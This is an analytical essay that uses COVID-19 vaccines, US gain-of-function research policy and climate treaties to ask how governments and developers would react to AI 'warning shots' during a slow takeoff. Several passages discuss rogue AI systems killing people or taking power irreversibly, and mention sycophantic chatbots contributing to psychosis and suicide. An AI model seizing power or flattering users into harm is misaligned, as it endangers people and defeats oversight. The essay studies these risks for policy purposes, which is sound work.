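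Developing a vaccine typically takes a decade or more, according to *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026). The paper puts the cost of developing and delivering the COVID-19 vaccines at $79.4 billion over 2020 and 2021. More than half of that, $42.7 billion, was advance purchase agreements, many of which committed governments to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Public and nonprofit funders contributed another $13.2 billion and companies $14.1 billion. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, took on much of the financial risk that normally makes companies proceed one step at a time. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed* (National Academy of Medicine) recommends the programme as a model for future emergencies.

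This goes well beyond the reflex Martin described. Staying at home protects a frightened person the same day, whereas buying an unproven vaccine means planning many months ahead and accepting that some of the money will be wasted. The emergency brought money and urgency, but the vaccines also depended on earlier research. Scientists had spent decades studying messenger RNA, the molecule on which the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines rely, and work on SARS and MERS had shown them which part of a coronavirus to target. Benjamin and colleagues leave the cost of that research out of their total. Without it, the same money spent in March 2020 would probably have produced a vaccine much later.

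### How many deaths the vaccines averted

Published estimates of the deaths averted by COVID-19 vaccination differ by a factor of more than ten. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of transmission to data from 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and then reran it without vaccines. They estimate that vaccination averted 14.4 million deaths in the year to 8 December 2021 based on official death counts, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year.

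Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 vaccination averted 2.5 million deaths up to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million (*Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024*, 2024; published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025). Only about 1.1 million of those deaths were averted before the Omicron variant, roughly the period that Watson and colleagues cover.

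For each age group, Ioannidis and colleagues multiply the number of vaccinated people by the share who would otherwise have caught the virus, the share of those who would have died, and the vaccine's effectiveness against death. They assume that 20% of the people vaccinated before any infection would otherwise have caught the virus by November 2021, which is just under 500 million people. In Benjamin and colleagues' use of Watson's model, vaccines prevented 1.5 billion infections. Ioannidis and colleagues also think that the earlier study overstated how deadly the virus was, especially for the old, and relied on short-term measurements of effectiveness. They put effectiveness against death at 75% before Omicron and 50% afterwards.

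Benjamin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2022 study by Watson and colleagues, explain why that study's estimate is higher than those of most other global studies. It uses excess deaths, which include deaths that poor countries never recorded, and it also counts the protection that vaccinated people give to others. This indirect protection cannot explain much of the gap with Ioannidis's estimate, because Watson and colleagues attribute 79% of the 19.8 million deaths averted to direct protection of the vaccinated.

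The larger figures may also be too high because people change their behaviour when deaths rise. Watson and colleagues assume that without vaccines people would have mixed just as they did in 2021, when many were relaxing because they had been vaccinated. The researchers say they could not predict how people would have responded instead. For high-income countries, their excess-death estimate implies 8 million additional deaths in a year, or about 22,000 a day, compared with 2.5 million over the whole pandemic up to that point. People who had stayed indoors when death rates were far lower would surely have done so again. Fewer people would then have died than the model implies, but they would have lived under restrictions for another year.

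The 14 to 20 million is therefore best read as the number of deaths vaccines prevented, given how people behaved in 2021. In a realistic year without vaccines, the number of additional deaths would probably have been lower, though not necessarily as low as Ioannidis and colleagues think. Their 20% is an assumption, and they allow that it could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. But even preventing 2.5 million deaths would be a major achievement.

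Vaccination also made the delay worthwhile. Ioannidis and colleagues assume that 44% of the world had caught the virus by November 2021 and everyone else had by October 2024. If that is roughly right, Dai's guess that half the world would be infected proved too low. Lockdowns and voluntary caution postponed many infections until after vaccination, although most people still caught the virus eventually.

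The strong reaction mainly benefited countries that could pay for vaccines early. COVAX, an international scheme, aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, but many of those countries missed the target. Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting it would have averted 45% more deaths in low-income countries.

### Learning from one variant to the next

Governments had several chances to practise as new variants of the virus appeared, and the dates support Krakovna's impression that they had become somewhat faster by the time of Omicron. South Africa reported the variant to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and the WHO classed it as a variant of concern two days later. In January 2020, a month had passed between the first notice and an international alarm.

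Her other examples, from a note she later added to her 2020 essay, *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, show weaker responses. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant in December 2020 because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas, although the value of acting early was well known by then. Canada and Britain responded to Omicron with travel bans when it was already spreading within their borders. Agreement that the virus is airborne came slowly, and staff in many buildings kept disinfecting surfaces long after this had stopped seeming useful. Learning to react sooner seems to have been easier for governments than learning to choose the right measure.

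Krakovna suggests that disasters caused by limited AI systems might give institutions similar practice. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah similarly presumes that people will learn from AI failures short of extinction. The variants offer some support for that, but they were versions of one disease, they arrived every few months, and doctors could identify them with a test.

### When a late reaction is enough

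A late reaction can prevent the worst only if people feel the harm early, it grows slowly enough for them to respond, and they survive the first losses. COVID-19 met all three conditions. Martin illustrates the second with hypothetical viruses. He thinks the measures of March 2020 would have worked perfectly, despite the delay before them, if each infected person had initially infected only 1.5 to 2 others, and would clearly have been inadequate if the number had been 8. In the three weeks between infection and death, four rounds of unrestrained spread multiply infections by about 5 if each person infects 1.5 others, by 81 if each infects 3, and by 4,096 if each infects 8.

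For AI, he imagines a take-off lasting a couple of years in which most people ignore the warnings and the smaller disasters, until attitudes suddenly change and governments impose bans just before the crisis, or just too late. A commenter on the essay doubts that even a timely ban would help for long, because developers would keep finding better algorithms that need less computing power. They expect such policies to last several years at most. If so, a timely ban would give researchers time, as lockdowns did, and its value would depend on whether they used it to find the equivalent of a vaccine.

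Another reader pointed out that isolating during a pandemic is in a person's own interest as well as good for everyone else, which seriously limits the comparison with AI. A person who stayed at home in March 2020 was safer whatever the neighbours did, but a company that stops developing a risky AI system gives up profit and remains exposed to its competitors' systems. The reflex Martin describes might still lead voters and governments to restrain such companies, though more slowly than it led people to stay at home.

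The harm also has to be something people can feel. In the discussion under *hinges and crises*, a 2022 forum post, one participant asked for an example of an AI crisis that would resemble COVID-19 in unfolding over weeks or years, being partly visible, and involving governments and the public. Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, suggested a world in which companies gradually hand more of their decisions to AI systems and everything speeds up. That example has the right timescale but no obvious equivalent of the daily death count. If the systems worked well on most days, people might have no particular reason to become more careful as they grew more dependent on them.

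The condition about survival bears on the track-record argument for partial mitigation, which Shah offered but did not accept. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* does make roughly that argument, saying that the median outcome of a crisis is usually what happens and that people should give less weight to the extremes. A commenter replied that the median outcome for AI might be extinction. A mediocre response to a pandemic still prevents some deaths, but if AI systems could take power irreversibly once they passed some threshold, a mediocre response to AI might have the same result as no response.

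In the exchange with Krakovna's readers, Shah said he would defend a probability of extinction below 80%, and probably below 50%, in a gradual take-off. His reason was that people could coordinate not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible. The lockdowns make such coordination somewhat more believable, since governments accepted enormous sacrifices within weeks. But those governments could lift the restrictions as soon as deaths fell, whereas a decision not to build powerful AI would have to hold for years, including years in which nothing went wrong.

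Martin quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying in 2020 that the response to the pandemic should make people more confident that they can act decisively when the stakes are high. In March of that year, however, Ord had told Axios, for *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*, that learning by trial and error works only while people still feel "the sting of the last error". He said the sting lasts a couple of election cycles, or sometimes generations, after which it becomes very hard to keep up the political will to pay for defences.

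## Research on dangerous viruses after COVID-19

Ord said that the sting of an error lasts a couple of election cycles. If so, governments should have spent the years after 2020 making another pandemic less likely. Writers on AI risk often judge governments by how they dealt with gain-of-function research, laboratory work that gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Scientists do this research to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus will escape and start a pandemic.

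### Soares's argument

Nate Soares used this as a test case in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), which he posted on LessWrong under his user name in October 2022. At the time, he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley. Since early 2021, he had been urging people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, to get governments to handle biological risks sensibly. He told them this would be practice for AI.

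Soares argued that gain-of-function research should have been easy to stop after a pandemic that killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Governments pay for much of it, and he saw little behind it except "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". Yet the world was nowhere near a ban, the American government was still funding the work, and the efforts of people who wanted change had achieved "approximately nothing". He considered AI a much harder case, because enormous commercial interests favour rushing ahead and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He concluded that if governments could not coordinate on gain-of-function research after a disaster, they would not coordinate on AI after a warning shot.

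Soares considered two reasons for hope. One is that AI might need only small and fairly crude government interventions, a view he said he did not really understand. The other is that sensible advisers gain influence as they become more senior. He had some sympathy with that view, but thought anyone relying on it should explain why such advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

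He had already raised the comparison with Carlsmith in 2021, when he gave the correction premise a probability of roughly 95% and Carlsmith gave it 40%. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling but expected a vivid enough AI disaster to have more effect than COVID-19 had. If a rogue system killed 50 million people before anyone regained control, Carlsmith could readily imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's largest computing clusters.

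In a March 2022 talk, Carlsmith doubted that COVID-19 had worked as a warning shot even for pandemics, because people he knew who were trying to prevent the next one had been disappointed by what governments did. He thought an AI system that killed people would certainly get attention, but he was less sure that the attention would make a repeat sufficiently unlikely.

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restated the argument in August 2025. It adds that biosecurity experts were worried about lax laboratories before 2020, and that dangerous pathogens had escaped from laboratories fairly regularly. Without taking a side on where the virus came from, it argues that even a remote chance that such research had just killed millions of people should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. It describes gain-of-function research worldwide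 as continuing "largely unfettered" and suggests that the problem may be harder to solve now that it is a partisan issue. A note says that the United States did seem inclined to stop paying for the work.

### American policy from 2014 to 2026

That concession turned out to be important because the United States has changed its rules several times, and it made the largest change after both versions of the argument had appeared.

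| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | The White House pauses new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| December 2017 | The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, lifts the pause, and a health department panel starts to review the riskiest proposals |
| May 2024 | The White House issues wider oversight rules, due to start a year later |
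| May 2025 | President Trump suspends federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and orders a new policy |
| July 2026 | The new policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment |

Soares's premise was correct when he wrote. In October 2022, American rules on dangerous virus research were looser than in 2015. Vaniver, a commenter on his post, noted that a 2021 Senate bill to make the old pause permanent had stalled. The bill would have cut off federal funds to any institution that did such research. Congress took a smaller step in December 2022, when it barred the health department from funding work on potential pandemic pathogens by foreign institutions in countries of concern.

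The 2014 funding pause suggests that a government can act without a very large disaster. It followed a dispute over experiments, public since 2011, that made bird flu spread between ferrets, and a series of accidents in federal laboratories in the summer of 2014. In one accident, CDC staff may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, though nobody fell ill. The government acted within months of those accidents, but after the COVID-19 pandemic began, it took more than five years to suspend funding. One likely reason is that nobody could dispute where the anthrax had come from, whereas the origin of COVID-19 was disputed.

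Trump's order of May 2025 called for a new policy within 120 days, but the government took more than fourteen months. In the meantime, NIH suspended 40 projects. The resulting policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

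The ban covers work on any biological agent, where earlier rules relied on lists. An experiment falls under it if it could do serious harm to society and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
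- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals meet the definition. A single independent body reviews doubtful cases, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until both the guidance and the review body exist.

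The ban has large gaps. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that it would need a new statute to stop the research at all American institutions. Institutions that take federal money must report any such work they do with other funds, and those that take none are only encouraged to set up similar checks. The policy encourages an end to the research worldwide, but the United States cannot require other countries to stop. According to MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*, the administration called on other countries to adopt similar restrictions.

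Other governments have tightened laboratory safety more than they have restricted particular experiments. China passed a biosecurity law in October 2020 that requires approval for high-risk biotechnology research. In 2024 the World Health Assembly urged the WHO's member states to manage laboratory risks better. Neither step bans gain-of-function research, and there is still no international agreement to end it.

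### Too broad and too narrow

The policy's critics also include Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight. He thinks it could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, as the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, an odd target for a policy against pandemics because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

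The American Society for Microbiology fears that the policy's broad definitions will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief argued for investment in safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The government responds that the policy allows work on essential medical products. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) also presents the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones, in its summary *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). But the new definition seems subjective too, since it depends on whether an experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

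One of Soares's commenters, Дмитрий Зеленский, had rejected the whole test in advance, arguing that a ban would be a mistake and that governments had shown good judgement by not imposing one in a panic. If he is right, the earlier lack of a ban should not count as a failure, nor the new ban as a success. But the disagreement is mostly about which research to ban. A government could stop attempts to make bird flu more transmissible while leaving research on tuberculosis antibodies alone, and the United States did something close to that in 2014.

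Narrower safety work has also moved slowly. In August 2026, NIH proposed extending its laboratory safety guidelines to all biological hazards (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The guidelines date from the 1970s and cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The agency had begun the process in September 2025 and took comments on the draft until 19 October 2026. One might have expected this kind of reform in 2021, since it would reduce the risk of a laboratory accident whether or not such an accident caused COVID-19.

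### Did anyone think it was a warning?

Nobody has settled where the virus came from. In June 2025 an expert group that advises the WHO concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the information needed to investigate one. That January, the CIA had judged a laboratory accident more likely, with low confidence. A laboratory accident would not necessarily have involved gain-of-function research, since a worker could have caught an unmodified virus from a sample collected in the wild.

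Fabian Schimpf, commenting on Soares's post, thought that this uncertainty might explain the lack of a response. If officials believed that the virus came from animals, they would not have seen the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. Another commenter, Roko, expected significant action if strong technical evidence of a laboratory origin appeared. On this view, governments failed to recognise the problem, rather than recognising it and being unable to act.

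The supplement's answer, that a remote chance should have been enough, is right when the expected harm is weighed against the benefit. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. A 5% chance that one line of research caused them amounts to 750,000 expected deaths, far too many to accept for a modest scientific benefit. But the case is weaker evidence of how governments will treat a clear warning, because they never had one.

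The lessons of an AI failure may be no clearer than those of COVID-19. The commenter habryka expected people to explain an AI disaster away, for example by blaming an evil chief executive and learning nothing general about AI systems. If Anyone Builds It imagines a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies responding that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build a better defence. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's, added that a possible laboratory leak is conceptually very close to a confirmed one, whereas an early AI accident is very different from a misaligned superintelligence. Governments that did not treat a possible leak as seriously as a confirmed one are therefore unlikely to treat an early AI accident as a warning about superintelligence.

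Bensinger's stronger reply to Schimpf was that governments were also neglecting investment in vaccines. Vaccines would protect people from a new virus wherever it came from, so uncertainty about COVID-19's origin can't excuse the neglect.

### The treaty and the money

Soares acknowledged that experts might know of better targets than a gain-of-function ban. The two obvious ones are international rules for the next pandemic and funding to prepare for it, and the record on both is mixed.

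The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States had stayed out of the final talks because Trump had announced in January that it would leave the WHO. The agreement commits countries to better surveillance and to managing the risks of laboratory work, but does not ban any type of research.

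Negotiators left the most contentious part of the agreement to an annex, which must settle how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and what they receive in return. Poorer countries did not want to hand over samples and then wait for vaccines, as many had to in 2021. Under the agreement, manufacturers that join the scheme would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The assembly asked for a finished annex by its meeting in May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it.

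A less prominent reform in 2024 went further. The World Health Assembly amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on outbreaks, to create a higher level of alarm called a pandemic emergency. The amendments took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. They address one of the faults the independent panel found in the rules in force in January 2020.

Governments have been slower to spend money. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, about 0.4% of the $16 trillion that Cutler and Summers estimated COVID-19 would cost the United States. An early version of President Biden's main spending bill included $30 billion for this, but the law Congress passed in 2022 left it out. Congress did approve smaller sums, and in 2023 the health department started a $5 billion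 programme to develop better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. In August 2025, under Trump, the department began to wind down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although the vaccines developed fastest in 2020 used that technology.

International funding has also fallen short. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that pandemic preparedness needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which they helped set up that year, opened with pledges of about $1.4 billion in total. It has paid for improvements in laboratories and surveillance, but on a much smaller scale than its founders estimated was needed.

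Research funding has also fallen for reasons unrelated to biosecurity. NIH ended more than 2,500 grants worth at least $3.2 billion between March and June 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*, though judges have ordered it to restore some of them. In October 2026, the agency revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. According to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026), researchers object that this conflicts with the network's purpose. The ban makes much more sense to people who think a scientist brought the COVID-19 virus back from a cave than to people who think it came from an animal market and expect the next pandemic virus to come from one too.

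Fear of AI has since revived some of the lost attention. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported in August 2026 that the administration was reviving biosecurity work it had cut, because officials worry that AI could help someone carry out a biological attack. These officials seem to have responded more to a possible future attack than to the pandemic.

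### Does failing at an easy task predict failing at a hard one?

The most popular reply to Soares came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who pointed out that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even when the first is harder. Governments are large and varied, and COVID-19 is only one case. He still put the chance of sane government behaviour on AI at about 10%, and said his reply would be much more convincing if people could find cases of governments handling something harder than COVID-19 well. Other commenters suggested several, including the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals and the slow spread of nuclear weapons.

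Vaniver and a commenter called Mau then argued about how much the failure shows. Vaniver thought that failing at things that seem easy must be evidence of being unable to do things that seem hard. Mau agreed, but said this is far weaker than claiming that policy probably can't deliver what AI safety needs. Mau is right, because a government that failed an easy test would be sure to fail a harder one only if ability were a single quantity. The more its performance depends on who is responsible, who is lobbying and which laws already exist, the less one result reveals about another. American policy on dangerous viruses illustrates this, since the same government paused the research in 2014, resumed it in 2017 and banned funding for it in 2026.

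Few people seem to have campaigned for a ban. LawrenceC observed that far more people at effective altruism conferences were interested in AI policy than in biological risk, and that most of those interested in biological risk worked on other things. Another commenter, mic, would not have been surprised if the movement had spent more hours on recruiting than on gain-of-function research. These comments undercut Soares's remark about valiant effort, for which he listed no campaigns. Vaniver answered that if people who cared about the problem had not thought such an obvious policy worth pursuing, that was a bad sign for their work on AI too. Vaniver may be right, but this is a criticism of the campaigners and is little evidence of what governments would do under pressure.

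LawrenceC also expected governments to take AI more seriously than pandemics because they see it as a matter of national security, especially in relation to China. They already had familiar tools they could use, such as export controls. A commenter, quanticle, replied that this might make things worse, since a government that fears losing a race to China may accept the risk of an uncontrollable system to win. Attention from security officials makes government action more likely, but those officials may well push for faster development.

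Mau also argued that AI might be easier to control than gain-of-function research in one respect, despite the money behind it, because fewer countries would have to agree. The supply chain for advanced computer chips passes through a few countries, so their governments could shape what everyone does with AI, at least for a time. Gain-of-function research has no comparable bottleneck, since a competent virology laboratory can do it almost anywhere.

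### Warnings to researchers

Several readers thought Soares was considering the wrong audience. The commenter evhub had always hoped that warning shots would influence AI companies that already worried about risk, and had not counted on governments. Rohin Shah agreed and added that a warning would lead to more alignment work and make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular safety techniques.

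Two commenters tried to put numbers on this. Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot unlikely, at below 10%, but gave an 80% chance that one would lead to more caution and more alignment work, and a 70% chance that this would then be enough. That makes 56% once a warning has occurred. A commenter called elifland considered only worlds that would otherwise end in disaster. There, a warning shot was 75% likely, but the later steps were much harder:

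0.50 (a good plan exists) × 0.35 (its supporters have enough influence) × 0.05 (it changes the outcome) ≈ 0.9%

The questions differ, but most of the gap comes from Larsen's confidence that developers would respond and that alignment is solvable in the time gained. habryka offered to bet against the 80%.

In January 2012, during the dispute over the ferret experiments, leading influenza researchers voluntarily agreed to pause that kind of work. They resumed it a year later. This small precedent shows that scientists can react faster than governments, but also that they may consider the matter closed while outsiders are still worried.

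If Anyone Builds It is also sceptical about the companies. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and redesign it. AI developers usually apply the kind of band-aid that Carlsmith described, without finding out what went wrong inside the system. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, was still a problem in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases in which it had contributed to psychosis and suicide. A company can therefore take a warning seriously without knowing how to act on it.

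### How much the ban changes

Soon after the post appeared, one reader asked whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within the next year would change Soares's view of warning shots. Such a restriction came nearly four years later. Another reader pointed out that campaigners in other fields expect a significant law to take six to ten years. By that standard, the American response to COVID-19 was slow but not abnormal, and Soares announced the result of his test too early.

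His claim about the world has held up better, since he was asking for international coordination and there has been hardly any on this research. The American ban shows that his "approximately nothing" was not permanent, and it should make people somewhat less confident that governments never act on such warnings. But it is weak evidence that they act in time, because the new policy came six and a half years after the first international alarm, and Martin imagined a take-off that lasted only a couple of years.

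The government stopped the research by ending its funding, which required no new law or agreement with other countries. Private investors pay for most of the development of advanced AI, so a government that wanted to stop it would have to forbid companies from spending their own money on it. American officials have not yet managed to do that even for privately funded virus research, which supports Soares's view that AI is the harder case.

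Politics explains the timing better than new evidence does. Little evidence about the virus's origin appeared between 2022 and 2025, but the presidency changed hands. In April 2025 the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 website with a page arguing that the virus had come from a laboratory, and the order to suspend funding followed within weeks. This is closer to a precedent in *If Anyone Builds It*, the American invasion of Iraq, in which officials used the largely unrelated attacks of September 2001 to get a policy they already wanted. Soares had considered a different route, in which sensible advisers slowly rise through the ranks. The supplement concludes that a warning about AI will help only if people in government are ready to use it.

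Executive action does not need agreement among experts, which is an advantage when they disagree. But its quality depends on what the people in power already believed, and here they restricted tuberculosis research and cut vaccine projects along with the experiments that worried biosecurity experts. Unless Congress writes the ban into law, any future president could withdraw the 2026 policy as easily as Trump replaced the 2024 one.

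## Climate change: known for decades, partly corrected

Governments have had much less room to doubt climate change than to doubt that dangerous virus research caused COVID-19. Carlsmith uses climate change to argue that a warning can reach everyone and still not be enough. He notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, that the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and that a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. The problem was still growing when he wrote, more than 30 years later.

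Counting from 1896 makes the response look slower than it was. Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish chemist who did that year's calculation, thought the warming would take many centuries and that people in cold countries would enjoy it. Politicians got something closer to a warning in 1965, when scientific advisers told President Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C, a range that still contains the best modern estimates. Thirteen years later, more than 150 governments signed a convention on climate change, which is a respectable pace for international politics. Most of the delay that matters to Carlsmith's argument came after governments had agreed that the danger was real.

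Similarly, Carlsmith expects some AI developers to keep using dangerous systems, either because they stand to gain or because they don't believe the warnings. Disbelief is more dangerous when there are many developers. If 20 developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging such a system safe, there is an 88% chance that at least one goes ahead. He compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it.

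### Why nobody stops alone

Firms have an incentive to keep emitting even when the damage exceeds what they gain. Suppose that emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide earns a firm $60, a figure invented for illustration, and does $190 of damage worldwide, the US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate in 2023. The world as a whole is $130 worse off, but the firm is about $60 better off because it bears almost none of the damage.

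A government could stop the firm by taxing each tonne at $190. But a country that bears 2% of the damage loses only $3.80 from the tonne, and if it counts the firm's earnings as part of its national income, it comes out $56.20 ahead by doing nothing. Stopping the firm would be in the country's own interest only if it bore at least about 32% of the world's damage, which is more than any country is likely to bear. Both the firm and its government could fully accept the science and still make the same decision.

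Carlsmith thinks developers of risky AI systems could be in the firm's position, with profit or global power in place of the $60. Competition could make their incentives worse than those of emitters. If one developer gets ahead by spending less time on safety tests, its rivals cut their own tests to keep up, which gives the first developer a reason to cut further. Countries do not face the same pressure to burn more coal when a neighbour burns it, except through trade. Carlsmith considers such spirals possible but not inevitable.

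### Treaties that anyone can leave

If no country will stop emitting alone, they could all agree to stop together. Suppose there are 50 identical countries, each emitting one tonne and bearing 2% of all damage. If everyone stops, each country gives up $60 and avoids $190 of damage, a gain of $130. But a country that keeps emitting while the other 49 stop gains $186.20, so each would prefer to stay out of the agreement while the others sign.

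In the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett and others worked out how large a treaty can grow if countries are free to join and leave. In this example, the limit is 16 members. A group of 15 would save each member 15 × $3.80 = $57 of damage, less than the $60 it costs to stop, so its members would not stop. With 16, each member saves $60.80 and comes out 80 cents ahead. None of them wants to leave, because the other 15 would then give up and the one that left would lose its 80 cents.

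A seventeenth country has no reason to join. Without joining, it already gets $60.80 of avoided damage at no cost. If it joined, it would net only 17 × $3.80 − $60 = $4.60. The treaty therefore prevents only 16 of the 50 tonnes, and almost all of the benefit goes to countries that did not sign. The model omits differences in countries' sizes and the pressure they can put on each other, but it explains why a treaty can be clearly good for everyone and still attract few serious commitments.

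Countries negotiating climate treaties have had to choose between strong commitments and wide membership. Under the 1992 climate convention, countries promised to avoid dangerous interference with the climate but accepted no binding cuts. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, rich countries accepted binding targets that averaged about 5% below 1990 emissions. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 a few months earlier against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada ratified it, then withdrew when its emissions were far above its target.

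Nearly every country joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, which lets each government choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing it. Governments are supposed to submit stronger pledges every five years. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, report that 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline, and that no member of the G20 group of large economies had strengthened its 2030 target. The climate treaties also lack the trade restrictions on non-members that gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals.

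### What Exxon knew

Some who gained from emissions also encouraged others to doubt the danger. Carlsmith mentions this only in passing, as denial "even in the face of clear evidence", but historians have since documented the oil company Exxon's part in it unusually well. In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, told its executives that burning fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. The next year he wrote that humanity had five to ten years before it might have to make hard decisions about energy. Exxon then fitted out a supertanker to measure carbon dioxide and hired scientists who built climate models.

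In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (*Science*, 2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared every available projection that ExxonMobil's scientists had produced or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average, the company's scientists projected 0.2°C of warming per decade, which is about what happened. Their forecasts were at least as good as those of independent researchers.

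The company's public statements were very different. Exxon belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed limits on emissions. In a 1997 speech in Beijing, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, falsely claimed that the earth was cooler than 20 years earlier and said that waiting another 20 years to act would make little difference. In an earlier study, from 2017, Supran and Oreskes found that about four fifths of Exxon's internal documents acknowledged that humans were causing climate change, while about four fifths of its paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times* cast doubt on it.

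ExxonMobil rejects the accusation and argues that its critics pick out isolated documents and mistake internal debate for deception. Its scientists did publish many of their results in academic journals, which weakens the charge of secrecy. In 2019 a New York judge cleared the company of misleading investors about the costs of climate rules, but that case was not about its public statements on climate science. The contrast between its research and its advertisements is still hard to explain innocently.

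It is less clear how much delay the campaign caused. In an Eos article on the 2025 climate figures, Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, holds "climate deception and obstruction by fossil fuel interests" directly responsible for the state of the world, along with the inaction of rich countries, but she gives no estimate of their effect. Most of the growth in emissions since 2000 came from China and other developing countries, where few people read the American newspapers that carried the campaign's advertisements. The campaign probably mattered most in the United States, whose absence weakened Kyoto from the start. But the firm and the country in the $60 example would have carried on even if every oil company had been honest.

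The Exxon case is mainly evidence about whether society would notice AI failures. A company's scientists can understand a danger very well for decades without the public or the government learning about it from the company. Outsiders had their own climate measurements and models, but they could be in a weaker position with an AI system that only its developer can examine.

### Emissions, forecasts and costs

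The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report compares countries' emissions with their climate goals. According to the October 2026 summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Emissions grew by about 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. We can roughly estimate emissions in the years of the two main agreements by working backwards from these rates.

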